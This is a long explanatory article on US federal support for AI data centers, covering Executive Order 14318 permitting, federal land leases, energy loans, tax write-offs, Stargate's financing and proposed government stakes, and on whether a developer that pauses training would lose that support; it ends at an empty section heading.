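# Government support for AI data centers, energy and computing, and whether it depends on scaling

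## What does government support for AI computing consist of?

Since January 2025 the US government has helped companies build the data centers that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. The help includes faster permits, leases on federal land, assistance with electricity, the prospect of loans and grants, partnerships with national laboratories, and the president's public backing. A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of the government's help goes instead to infrastructure companies, which own land, power plants or buildings and lease them out. This matters more since 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for safety reasons, raising the question of whether a developer that pauses keeps its support or a competitor gets it.

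### Why frontier AI needs so much power

Data centers train AI models and run the finished models for users, which is called inference. In training, many thousands of chips work together to adjust a model's internal numbers. The chips constantly exchange results, so they have to share one very fast network, and in practice companies have packed them onto a few enormous sites. Operators can spread inference over more places. In Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate (OpenAI's program of very large data centers), each building can hold up to 50,000 Nvidia chips on a single network, according to Crusoe (2025), the company that builds there.

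Engineers measure the size of a data center by the electric power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers by satellite. Epoch AI also found that the power drawn by the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Training is a large part of the reason, because the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

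Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the Abilene site at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of computing hardware, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates from late 2025 range from $35 billion per gigawatt, by the brokerage Bernstein, to $50 to $60 billion, by Nvidia, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Quartz (2026) cited a projection of $600 to $700 billion for 2026.

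For AI data centers, electricity is often harder to get than capital. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, examined 12 military sites and 17 Department of Energy sites in *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026). Nearly all lacked enough existing generation to run a gigawatt data center, and at that size the new power supply would cost about as much as building the data center. Transmission lines are also full in many areas, according to Michael McNamara, who runs the energy infrastructure company Lancium (Robb, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, 2025). Local opposition is growing too. In Heatmap News polling, 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). Land, approvals and grid connections from a government are therefore valuable even to very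 rich companies.

### Who owns what in Abilene

Lancium owns the Abilene campus. It built a 200 MW substation there, began building a 1 GW one, and leases part of the land to Crusoe, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development agency. Lancium provides only the land and power. Crusoe constructs the buildings through a $15 billion joint venture, with money from the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Electricity comes mainly from the regional grid. A 350 MW gas plant on the site serves as backup, according to Oracle.

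Oracle, a cloud company, agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to a Financial Times report cited by DBTA. Oracle also buys the chips that go inside. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle, according to The Decoder, which cited the same newspaper. By September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around November 1.

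OpenAI does not own the land, substations, buildings or chips at Abilene, its flagship site, where it is the customer of a tenant. An official who wanted to take the site away from OpenAI would have to act against Lancium, Crusoe or Oracle. Ownership varies among developers, though. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, has Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data center in the world.

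The federal government can provide land for AI computing before any AI developer is involved. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (July 2026) set out plans for a 1.8 GW campus at the department's Paducah site in Kentucky, without naming a company that would train or run models there. The department will remain the landowner. Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and run the campus, and NextEra Energy will build and own 2 GW of gas-fired generation. Big Rivers Electric will supply the power wholesale to a local cooperative, Jackson Purchase Energy, which will resell it. The investors expect to spend more than $100 billion of private money and to finish in 2031.

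### What the government gives, and to whom

A large data center can need federal approval for its air pollution, for building on wetlands or for harm to protected species, and a federal agency often has to study the environmental effects first. In *Executive Order 14318* (2025), President Trump told agencies to speed up these reviews and approvals for large AI data centers and for the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that serve them. The help with permits goes to the Project Sponsor, the project's lead backer as determined by a cabinet secretary. At a site like Abilene, that could be Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which shortens federal reviews and the time for lawsuits against many kinds of infrastructure.

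Government help with power mostly speeds up projects, but the new law also imposes costs on data centers. The benefits go first to utilities and power companies. For example, upgrades along existing grid corridors no longer need a federal environmental review, according to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). Data centers that connect from December 3 onward may not shift the extra cost of serving them to other retail customers. They must give financial assurances before a utility builds for them, and the utility can still recover its costs if they leave early. States may put data centers in a separate class with worse terms than factories get. Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026) reports that new data centers will need a plan to either pay for the extra demand or build their own supply.

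The government has so far awarded land to infrastructure companies, none of which trains frontier models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a branch of the Department of Energy, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In March 2026 the Army made conditional deals with the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and with the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The source for the Army deals is a secondhand report from the Vietnamese site Soha, *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*, which drew on Business Insider and Futurism. The Army has since offered land at nine more installations. According to TechRadar's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, the main condition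 is that bidders bring their own generation, which must be able to take over within an hour of a grid failure and run for 14 days.

Federal funding is the least specific form of support. Trump's July 2025 order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to start an initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a project's output. Eligibility is again limited to Qualifying Projects, which meet the order's tests of size or national security or are designated by a cabinet secretary. The order sets no amount, and spending under it depends on what Congress appropriates. State tax breaks are more concrete. Texas, for example, exempts qualifying data center equipment from its 6.25% sales tax (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). Where a cloud company buys the chips, as Oracle does in Abilene,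 it would receive the direct saving from such a break.

The government supports AI developers directly through partnerships with the national laboratories. The Department of Energy began the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to science. As part of the mission, AI companies work with the laboratories, often under a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually does not oblige anyone to pay.

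Trump has also endorsed AI developers directly. He was the first to announce Stargate officially, just after his inauguration (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). On September 29, 2026, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. The guests included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to NewsBricks' *Trump Administration Rebrands AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, and company leaders signed a voluntary accord on safety. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*), so an "SI data center" in a federal notice is an AI data center. Existing statutes, contracts and grants keep the old term (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*).

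The main federal acts, in order of date:

| Date | What the government did | Who stood to gain first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14, 2025 | President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure; Trump revoked it in July | Data center builders | Trump administration |
| January 2025 | Trump announced Stargate | OpenAI and its partners | O'Brien |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on permits, land and financing | Sponsors of large data center, power and chip projects | Trump administration |
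| November 2025 | The Department of Energy began the Genesis Mission and asked for offers at Paducah | AI developers; infrastructure companies | Department of Energy (for Paducah) |
| March 2026 | The Army made conditional deals for Fort Bliss and Dugway | Carlyle, CyrusOne | Soha |
| July 2026 | The Department of Energy chose partners at Savannah River and Paducah | Amentum, Brookfield, NextEra | World Nuclear News; Department of Energy |
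| September 29, 2026 | Trump ordered the change from AI to SI; companies signed the voluntary accord | Developers, through publicity | Hindustan Times; NewsBricks |
| Late 2026 | The Army offered land at nine installations | Bidders with their own power supply | TechRadar |
| November 9, 2026 | The permitting act passed a Senate procedural vote; Trump signed it on December 3 | Builders of power lines, pipelines and data centers | Saxena; Neenan |

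### Two claims about scaling and support

People who worry about the effect of a pause can make two claims, and they need separate evidence.

The July 2025 order rewards the size of a data center, whether or not its developer is training larger models. One way to qualify is to add more than 100 MW of electric load for AI "inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation", so a data center that only served existing models to users would pass. A developer could therefore stop training without making any of its buildings smaller. The order's stated aim, to "vault the United States further into the lead", gives some support to the view that the government helps developers because they train ever larger models, and that a developer that stops becomes less worth helping. The text of the order can't show whether officials favor companies at the frontier in practice.

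The other claim is that a developer that paused would lose its support to rivals. This conflates three events. In a withdrawal, the government ends its support and does not necessarily give it to anyone else. In a redirection, the government takes support from one company and gives it to a competitor. In a re-letting, a private landlord leases unused capacity to another customer, and the government need not be involved.

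How likely each event is depends on what could trigger it. The clearest trigger would be a condition written in law. Texas, for example, requires at least $200 million of investment over five years and at least 20 jobs in the county for its sales tax exemption. A company that falls short does not qualify, whatever officials think of it. The equivalent for the first claim would be a rule that a recipient must keep training frontier models or match its competitors.

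A preference takes effect earlier, when officials choose among applicants. Under the July 2025 order, the Departments of the Interior and Energy consult the Department of Commerce on which sponsors should get federal sites. If Commerce preferred companies whose customers were scaling quickly, and an AI developer paused, the data center company it rents from might be passed over in the next round. Leases already signed would not change.

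Officials' discretion is even less constrained. Four cabinet secretaries can each designate a Qualifying Project, and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a sponsor that fell out of favor would need another legal basis to sue. The December 2026 law gives some protection by barring agencies from interfering in specified ways with a privately sponsored project once it holds all its federal approvals. But the exceptions include breaches of the permit and, much more broadly, any action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". Courts will have to decide how much protection that exception leaves.

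A data center's landlord has a financial reason to re-let empty space, even without a policy motive. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW AI data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, most of which is due whether or not the chips are in use. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta considered taking the space, with Nvidia helping the talks along, but Microsoft took it within the month. OpenAI had not paused anything and said it preferred to put the capacity elsewhere. If a pause had been the reason, a competitor would still have ended up in buildings once meant for OpenAI, and the decision would still have been Crusoe's.

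## Who pays for Stargate and other large AI data centers?

Private investors and lenders are paying for Stargate, and most federal money for AI data centers, energy and computing goes to power companies. OpenAI leases data centers that other companies borrow money to build, so the lenders depend on OpenAI being able to pay rent for many years. In November 2025 this led to a public argument about whether taxpayers should guarantee the debt.

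### The announcement of January 2025

Trump presented Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day in office. He appeared with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Oracle founder Larry Ellison, and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Trump described a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create more than 100,000 jobs almost immediately.

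Stargate's partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm (Fortune, 2025). SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. No US government body was among the funders.

The partners did not yet have all of the first $100 billion. Part of it would be debt from outside lenders, which SoftBank still had to raise, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI and was advising Trump at the time, wrote on X that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, where work had already begun. Neither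 post settles whether the partners had the money. Companies usually raise money for infrastructure one project at a time, so construction in Texas could be underway while much of the total was still unraised.

Work at Abilene had started well before the announcement. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant there five months earlier, got its permit in six days and ordered the first ten turbines in December 2024.

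Trump publicized Stargate on the day it was announced and said he would help through emergency declarations. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. He announced no federal loan, grant or guarantee.

### What OpenAI has built, signed and dropped

By April 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 GW of AI computing capacity in the United States, years ahead of its 2029 target, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. That figure must include contracts for capacity that did not yet exist. OpenAI had signed for 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW with Amazon. The servers running OpenAI's services had a total capacity of only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*.

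Spending also looks modest beside the $500 billion headline figure. Epoch AI estimates $31.2 billion for Abilene, about 6% of that total. Much of the rest is several years away. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI signed a 1.2 GW lease in January 2026 with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds power plants and data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. In New Mexico, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common measure of computing power, by the end of 2028. The largest commitment is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 GW in August (OpenAI, 2026).

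| Site | Main company besides OpenAI | Size | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Oracle | 824 MW of computing hardware | Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September | Epoch AI |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | Lease signed in January | POWER Magazine |
| New Mexico | Oracle | 5.1 million H100 equivalents by end of 2028 | Under construction | Epoch AI |
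| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, Nvidia | About 8 GW of computing hardware | Lease signed in August; first 800 MW due in 2028 | OpenAI |
| Georgia (Project Camellia) | Georgia Power | 3.2 GW of electricity supply | In development; first power possible in 2028 | Radar Digital |

Besides turning down the Abilene expansion, OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom over energy costs and dropped one in Norway, The Decoder reported. Oracle has delivered buildings at Abilene since March 2026, contradicting a LeMagIT report from that month that OpenAI and Oracle were giving up the site altogether.

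Elections may reduce OpenAI's computing capacity more than its own decisions have. Candidates who favor moratoriums or stricter conditions on data centers won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio in November 2026. OpenAI's executives then discussed whether to lower their capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had announced no cuts or delays by November 6.

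### How the Ohio campus gets its money

The Ohio project has more kinds of backing than any other Stargate site. SB Energy will build, own and run the data center. OpenAI will start paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available, and it plans to use its revenue and money raised from investors. OpenAI says it sized the lease for its "projected long-term needs for frontier training" and for growing demand for its products.

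SB Energy put the cost of the first 800 MW at $10 billion (Donaldson 2026, *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio*). That is $12.5 billion per gigawatt, a third of what Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, so SB Energy's figure probably leaves out the chips. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost about $300 billion.

Japan, a different funder, will provide $33.3 billion for the power plant under its trade deal with the United States, according to Reuters' *Japan’s SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026). SB Energy plans 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation there. Japan pledged up to $550 billion for American projects in return for a 15% cap on tariffs on most of its exports to the United States, and the US government selects the projects, according to POWER Magazine. Federal officials thereby steered $33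 billion to an infrastructure company without using money appropriated by Congress. SB Energy is also putting $4.2 billion into transmission lines with AEP Ohio, the local utility.

OpenAI benefits from this money as the tenant and as a part owner of SB Energy, in which it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in January 2026. It is still far from certain that the plant will be built. Analysts see more pitfalls than promise in it, according to *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026). OpenAI says the campus depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

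Nvidia carries much of the risk that OpenAI might leave. It is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and backing the borrowing for land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW of the campus, with an option to cover about another 3.75 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If OpenAI cancels the lease and SB Energy finds no other tenant, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia would cover any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). In return, the campus will use only Nvidia hardware.

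Under those terms, if OpenAI gives up the lease, SB Energy would first look for another customer, and Nvidia would pay only if SB Energy couldn't find one. Neither would happen if OpenAI stopped training models but kept paying rent.

### How a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing

A guarantor promises to repay a lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a data center company wants to borrow $1 billion for a year, and the lender could earn 4% with no risk by buying government bonds. The lender thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will default. In that case it expects to get back $400 million, or 40% of the loan. To do as well as it would with bonds, the lender needs an interest rate *r* at which

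0.95 × (1 + *r*) + 0.05 × 0.40 = 1.04

Without a government guarantee, the lender would need to charge about 7.4% on a $1 billion loan, or $74 million in interest. If the government guarantees the whole debt, the lender bears no risk of the company defaulting and can accept 4%, or $40 million. The company saves about $34 million.

The government now bears the risk of default. It has a 5% chance of paying the lender $1.04 billion and recovering $400 million, an expected loss of $32 million. A fee of that size would make the guarantee roughly neutral for taxpayers, who otherwise subsidize the borrower. Real lenders also charge for uncertainty about the probability of default, so the borrower's saving could be larger in an industry as new as AI.

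Nvidia's promise in Ohio works the same way, except that its shareholders take the place of taxpayers. A direct federal loan can have a similar effect if the government charges less interest than a bank would.

### OpenAI's requests and the backstop dispute

Nine months before Nvidia made that promise, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested similar support from the federal government. She said in an interview in early November 2025 that the government could "backstop" the company's data center investments. She soon said that the word had "muddied the point", and on November 6 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was not looking for a bailout.

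OpenAI had nevertheless asked the government for financial help twice that year. In March it proposed tax credits, loans and other government-directed tools. On October 27 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane asked for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president finance industries important to national defense. On November 18 the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to the White House in which Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described both requests.

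Lehane's letter also asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centers, AI server makers and parts for the electricity grid, according to SiliconANGLE (2025) and Business Day (2025). This tax credit, part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, repays 35% of what companies invest in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. OpenAI based its argument on competition with China, which added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW, according to OpenAI (2025).

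A 35% credit on a one-gigawatt data center built at Abilene's cost of $38 billion would be worth at most about $13 billion, and probably less because some of the spending would not qualify. As with state tax breaks, the credit would normally go to the owners, which in Abilene are Crusoe and Oracle, and OpenAI would gain only through lower rent.

Altman repeated the request for the tax credit on November 7, the day after he ruled out a bailout. He presented it as help for American industry as a whole, including makers of turbines, transformers and steel. The two positions are consistent in one respect, because a tax credit costs the government a known share of what a company has already invested, while a guarantee leaves the government with the loss if the company fails. But a credit for AI data centers would have given the most money to the companies that built the most of them, and those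 leasing data centers to OpenAI were among the largest builders.

Warren accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees are useful tools, but she objected to who would carry the losses. She cited reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so deeply that Washington would have to step in. She asked for an answer by December 1 on whether officials had discussed or planned a backstop for any AI company.

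David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already written on X on November 6 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. He was talking about bankruptcy, so his reasoning applies less directly to a solvent company that pauses, but an official who sees frontier developers as interchangeable has little reason to protect any one of them.

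### Section 3 and the loans Washington has made

Section 3 of the Trump administration's July 2025 order calls for the Commerce Department's initiative and tells every relevant agency to report existing funds that could help Qualifying Projects. The money would be tied to the project, so a landlord such as Crusoe or SB Energy could receive it. A developer that built for itself could too, and OpenAI plans to own and run some future campuses.

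Another clause makes federal money easier to accept. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must review the environmental effects of their major actions, which can include financing a project. The order tells agencies to presume that the government lacks substantial control over a project if it covers less than half the cost. A $4 billion federal loan toward a $10 billion data center would therefore not normally require a review by itself.

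The federal loans most relevant to data centers have come from the Department of Energy, under programs older than the order. Its loan office, now the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, funds energy and manufacturing projects that contribute to energy security and grid reliability, according to the department's *Office of Energy Dominance Financing* (2024). The office has about $250 billion to lend, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*. Under President Biden, it concentrated on clean energy and alternative-fuel vehicles. It now also lends for natural gas, which banks have usually financed, according to NS Energy's *US DOE approves $5.1bn loan to Alliant Energy for power projects*.

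None of the borrowers is an AI developer. In November 2025 the Department of Energy's loan office closed a loan to restart a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to the department's *Learn more about Loans*. In July 2026 it lent to the grid company AEP Texas for roughly 100 transmission projects. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) linked that loan to demand from data centers, while the department stressed lower bills and a stronger grid. The loan to Alliant Energy, a utility in Iowa and Wisconsin, shows how policy changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration offered about $3 billion for clean generation and batteries. The Trump administration closed a larger package with new gas plants first on the list, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE closes $5.1 billion loan package for Alliant Energy* (2026). The department called it the administration's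 tenth loan closing.

Two federal loan offers to owners of nuclear plants are more closely tied to AI. Constellation Energy would raise the output of eight plants by nearly 1,100 MW. Google and Amazon have signed 20-year agreements that support 1,080 MW of new capacity at Constellation's plants, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026). The other borrower, Vistra, would add 433 MW at three plants from which Meta already buys power, according to Asianet Newsable's *VST Stock Adds 4%*. Google and Meta are frontier developers as well as cloud or internet companies, so federal credit reaches developers here, but only as customers of the borrowers.

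The department will sign final contracts for these two offers only if the companies meet its technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, and Constellation says it hasn't made a final decision on any upgrade. The department has also offered loans toward ten large new reactors, which would probably help utilities such as Dominion Energy and Entergy, according to Walton (2026), *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*.

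| Borrower | Type of company | Federal amount | Purpose | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Texas | Infrastructure (grid) | Up to $3.26 billion | Transmission lines in Texas | Closed July 2026 | Patteson |
| Alliant Energy | Infrastructure (utility) | $5.1 billion | 2.6 GW of new or upgraded capacity, mostly gas and storage | Closed October 2026 | The Vanguard USA |
| Vistra | Infrastructure (power) | $4.2 billion | 433 MW more from nuclear plants | Conditional | Asianet Newsable |
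| Constellation Energy | Infrastructure (power) | Up to $5 billion | Nearly 1.1 GW more from nuclear plants | Conditional, October 2026 | The Vanguard USA |
| Builders of ten reactors | Infrastructure (power) | $17.5 billion | New large reactors | Offered June 2026 | Walton |

The five rows add up to about $35 billion, of which only $8.4 billion is in closed loans. That is a little over 1% of the $600 to $700 billion that the four biggest technology investors were on course to spend in 2026, and it pays for electricity that homes and factories will also use. It is also hard to say how much the loans add to the power supply. Constellation's customers had already backed more than $7 billion of its investment before the department offered the loan, though its chief executive said the loan would help the company move faster.

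### Tax write-offs for equipment

Companies that buy AI chips get federal help through ordinary tax law, so they don't have to apply and no official chooses among them. The tax act that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, lets a business deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the year it starts using it. Without that rule, a company would spread the deduction for computers over several years.

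If a company buys $1 billion of chips, pays the 21% federal corporate tax rate and has enough profit, deducting the full cost in the first year cuts that year's tax bill by $210 million. The total deduction is the same as before, so the company benefits by having the money sooner. That can matter a good deal if it is borrowing to buy more chips.

Like the credit, the write-off goes to the owner. In Abilene that is Oracle, an infrastructure company, while Google and Meta get it for the chips they own. A developer with large losses gets little immediate benefit even from its own chips, because it has no profit to deduct their cost from. The write-off is the same whether the chips train new models or run existing ones.

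### Government stakes in companies

The administration has also taken ownership stakes in companies, so far only suppliers. In August 2025 it agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, with a right to another 5% if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories. A month earlier the Pentagon had put $400 million into MP Materials, a rare earths miner, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Much of the Intel money came from existing chip subsidies that the government converted into shares, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). Neither company trains frontier models or runs data centers for companies that do.

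A government stake in OpenAI would move value from the company to the government. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to give the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation at the time, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The shares would go into a public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Altman wanted other American AI companies to contribute the same share, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Thubron reported that Anthropic was not part of such talks. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

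Critics of government stakes in AI developers warn that the government would be both shareholder and regulator of the same companies. The conflict would be sharpest over a pause in AI development. If the government held shares in OpenAI alone, any halt that lowered the company's value would cost the Treasury money, and officials would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals. Equal stakes in every large developer, as Altman proposed, would remove most of the reason for favoritism, but the government would still have a financial interest in the whole industry's growth and therefore a reason to oppose a pause that all the developers joined.

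## What do faster permits and priority for power give, and to whom?

Faster permits and help with electricity are available to more companies than federal loans are, and neither depends on whether an AI developer is training new models. The sponsor of almost any very large AI data center is eligible for faster permits. The power measures mostly help utilities, power plant owners and anyone who wants to connect a very large building, such as a factory, to the grid.

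### Which projects qualify for faster permits

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), reserves its benefits for Qualifying Projects. To qualify, a project must first fall into one of two categories. A Data Center Project is a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electric load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or generating synthetic data (artificial data for training models). A Covered Component Project builds or makes something that such data centers depend on, such as transmission lines, gas turbines, chips or network switches.

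The project must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as the Secretary of Commerce determines.
- The project adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- The project protects national security, a phrase the order does not define.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A data center that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI qualifies automatically, because adding more than 100 MW of load is enough to meet the conditions. The conditions matter more to suppliers. A $200 million substation for a new campus falls below the $500 million threshold and uses hardly any power itself, so its builder would have to qualify on national security grounds or persuade one of the four secretaries to designate it.

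The list of power sources covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run on demand around the clock. It leaves out wind and solar, although many data center operators rely on them to meet their renewable energy targets, according to *Watt's Next?*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm adds that new transmission lines will carry wind and solar power too.

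### Three sites under the test

Suppose an infrastructure company builds a 300 MW campus and leases it to a developer that uses all of it for training. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $11.4 billion. Its size and purpose make it a Data Center Project, and it meets both the load and spending conditions.

If the developer stops training and uses the same chips to run finished models for its users, the campus still qualifies, because inference counts as much as training. The order has no later check on what a tenant runs and no procedure for revoking the status. A sponsor still waiting for a wetlands permit when its tenant paused training would remain eligible for faster treatment.

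A 60 MW research cluster would not qualify even if it cost $2 billion, because it is too small to be a Data Center Project and so can't use the $500 million condition. A cabinet secretary couldn't designate it either, because the secretaries can designate only projects that already fall into one of the two categories. If the owner later added another 60 MW, officials would have to decide whether the two halves were a single facility, and the order has no rule for that.

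| Site | New load for AI | Data Center Project? | Qualifying Project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus used for training | 300 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Same campus, used only to serve users | 300 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Research cluster costing $2 billion | 60 MW | No | No |

A developer could therefore train innovative models on a small site and get none of the order's benefits, while the owner of a campus that only serves chatbot users gets all of them.

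### What a Qualifying Project gets

Environmental review under NEPA is the best-known cause of federal delay, but a data center on private land that needs no federal approval or money may not have to go through it.

Categorical exclusions let agencies skip the detailed review for types of action that normally have little effect on the environment. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and it told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. The order still limits new exclusions to actions without significant effects, so one could cover a routine access road but would be harder to defend for a gas plant next to a protected wetland.

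The order presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost needs no review, but this covers only the aid. If the same data center needs a federal permit to fill wetlands, the permit can still require a review. An opponent could also argue that an agency has real control over a project even if it pays less than half the cost.

The order also uses FAST-41, a permitting program Congress created in 2015. When an agency brings a Qualifying Project to the federal permitting council, the council's director has 30 days to name it a transparency project and may publish its permit schedule on the public Permitting Dashboard. The director must then speed up its move to "covered project" status, for which agencies agree on a joint timetable. Listing a project is optional, and a published schedule doesn't guarantee approval. But a developer whose lease starts on a fixed date may find a reliable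 schedule nearly as useful as a short one.

Other provisions concern air, water, contaminated land and protected species:

| Subject | Who must act | Deadline | What sponsors could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing NEPA exclusions | All relevant agencies | August 2, 2025 | Less paperwork for minor federal actions |
| Air, water, waste and chemical rules | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | None | Easier permits on federal and private land |
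| Reuse of contaminated sites | EPA | January 19, 2026 | Guidance on quicker reviews |
| Wetlands and river permits | Army | January 19, 2026 | Possibly one general permit for data center work |
| Endangered species | Interior, Commerce and the agency handling the project | After officials identify federal sites | One consultation covering ten years of common construction work |

The wetlands provision shows how builders would save time. A builder who wants to fill part of a wetland normally needs a permit under the Clean Water Act. For some kinds of work, the Army has issued nationwide permits, and a builder who meets their terms doesn't need an individual decision. The order required the Army to consider whether data centers need their own nationwide permit, but not to issue one.

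The endangered species provision depends on the order's plans for federal land, and the Energy Department had already chosen four sites when the order came out, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The other deadlines have all passed, but an agency could meet each of them by finishing a list, a review or a guidance document, none of which speeds up a particular project. The number of data centers that got a permit sooner, and by how many months, would be a better measure, but the order doesn't require any agency to report either figure, so its practical effect is hard to judge.

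The order's effect will probably vary a lot between sites. In Abilene, for example, Crusoe got the permit for its gas plant in six days, before the order, so a faster federal process could hardly have helped with that step. The order should help most where a project crosses wetlands or federal land, or needs a long transmission line.

### Emergency orders for old power plants

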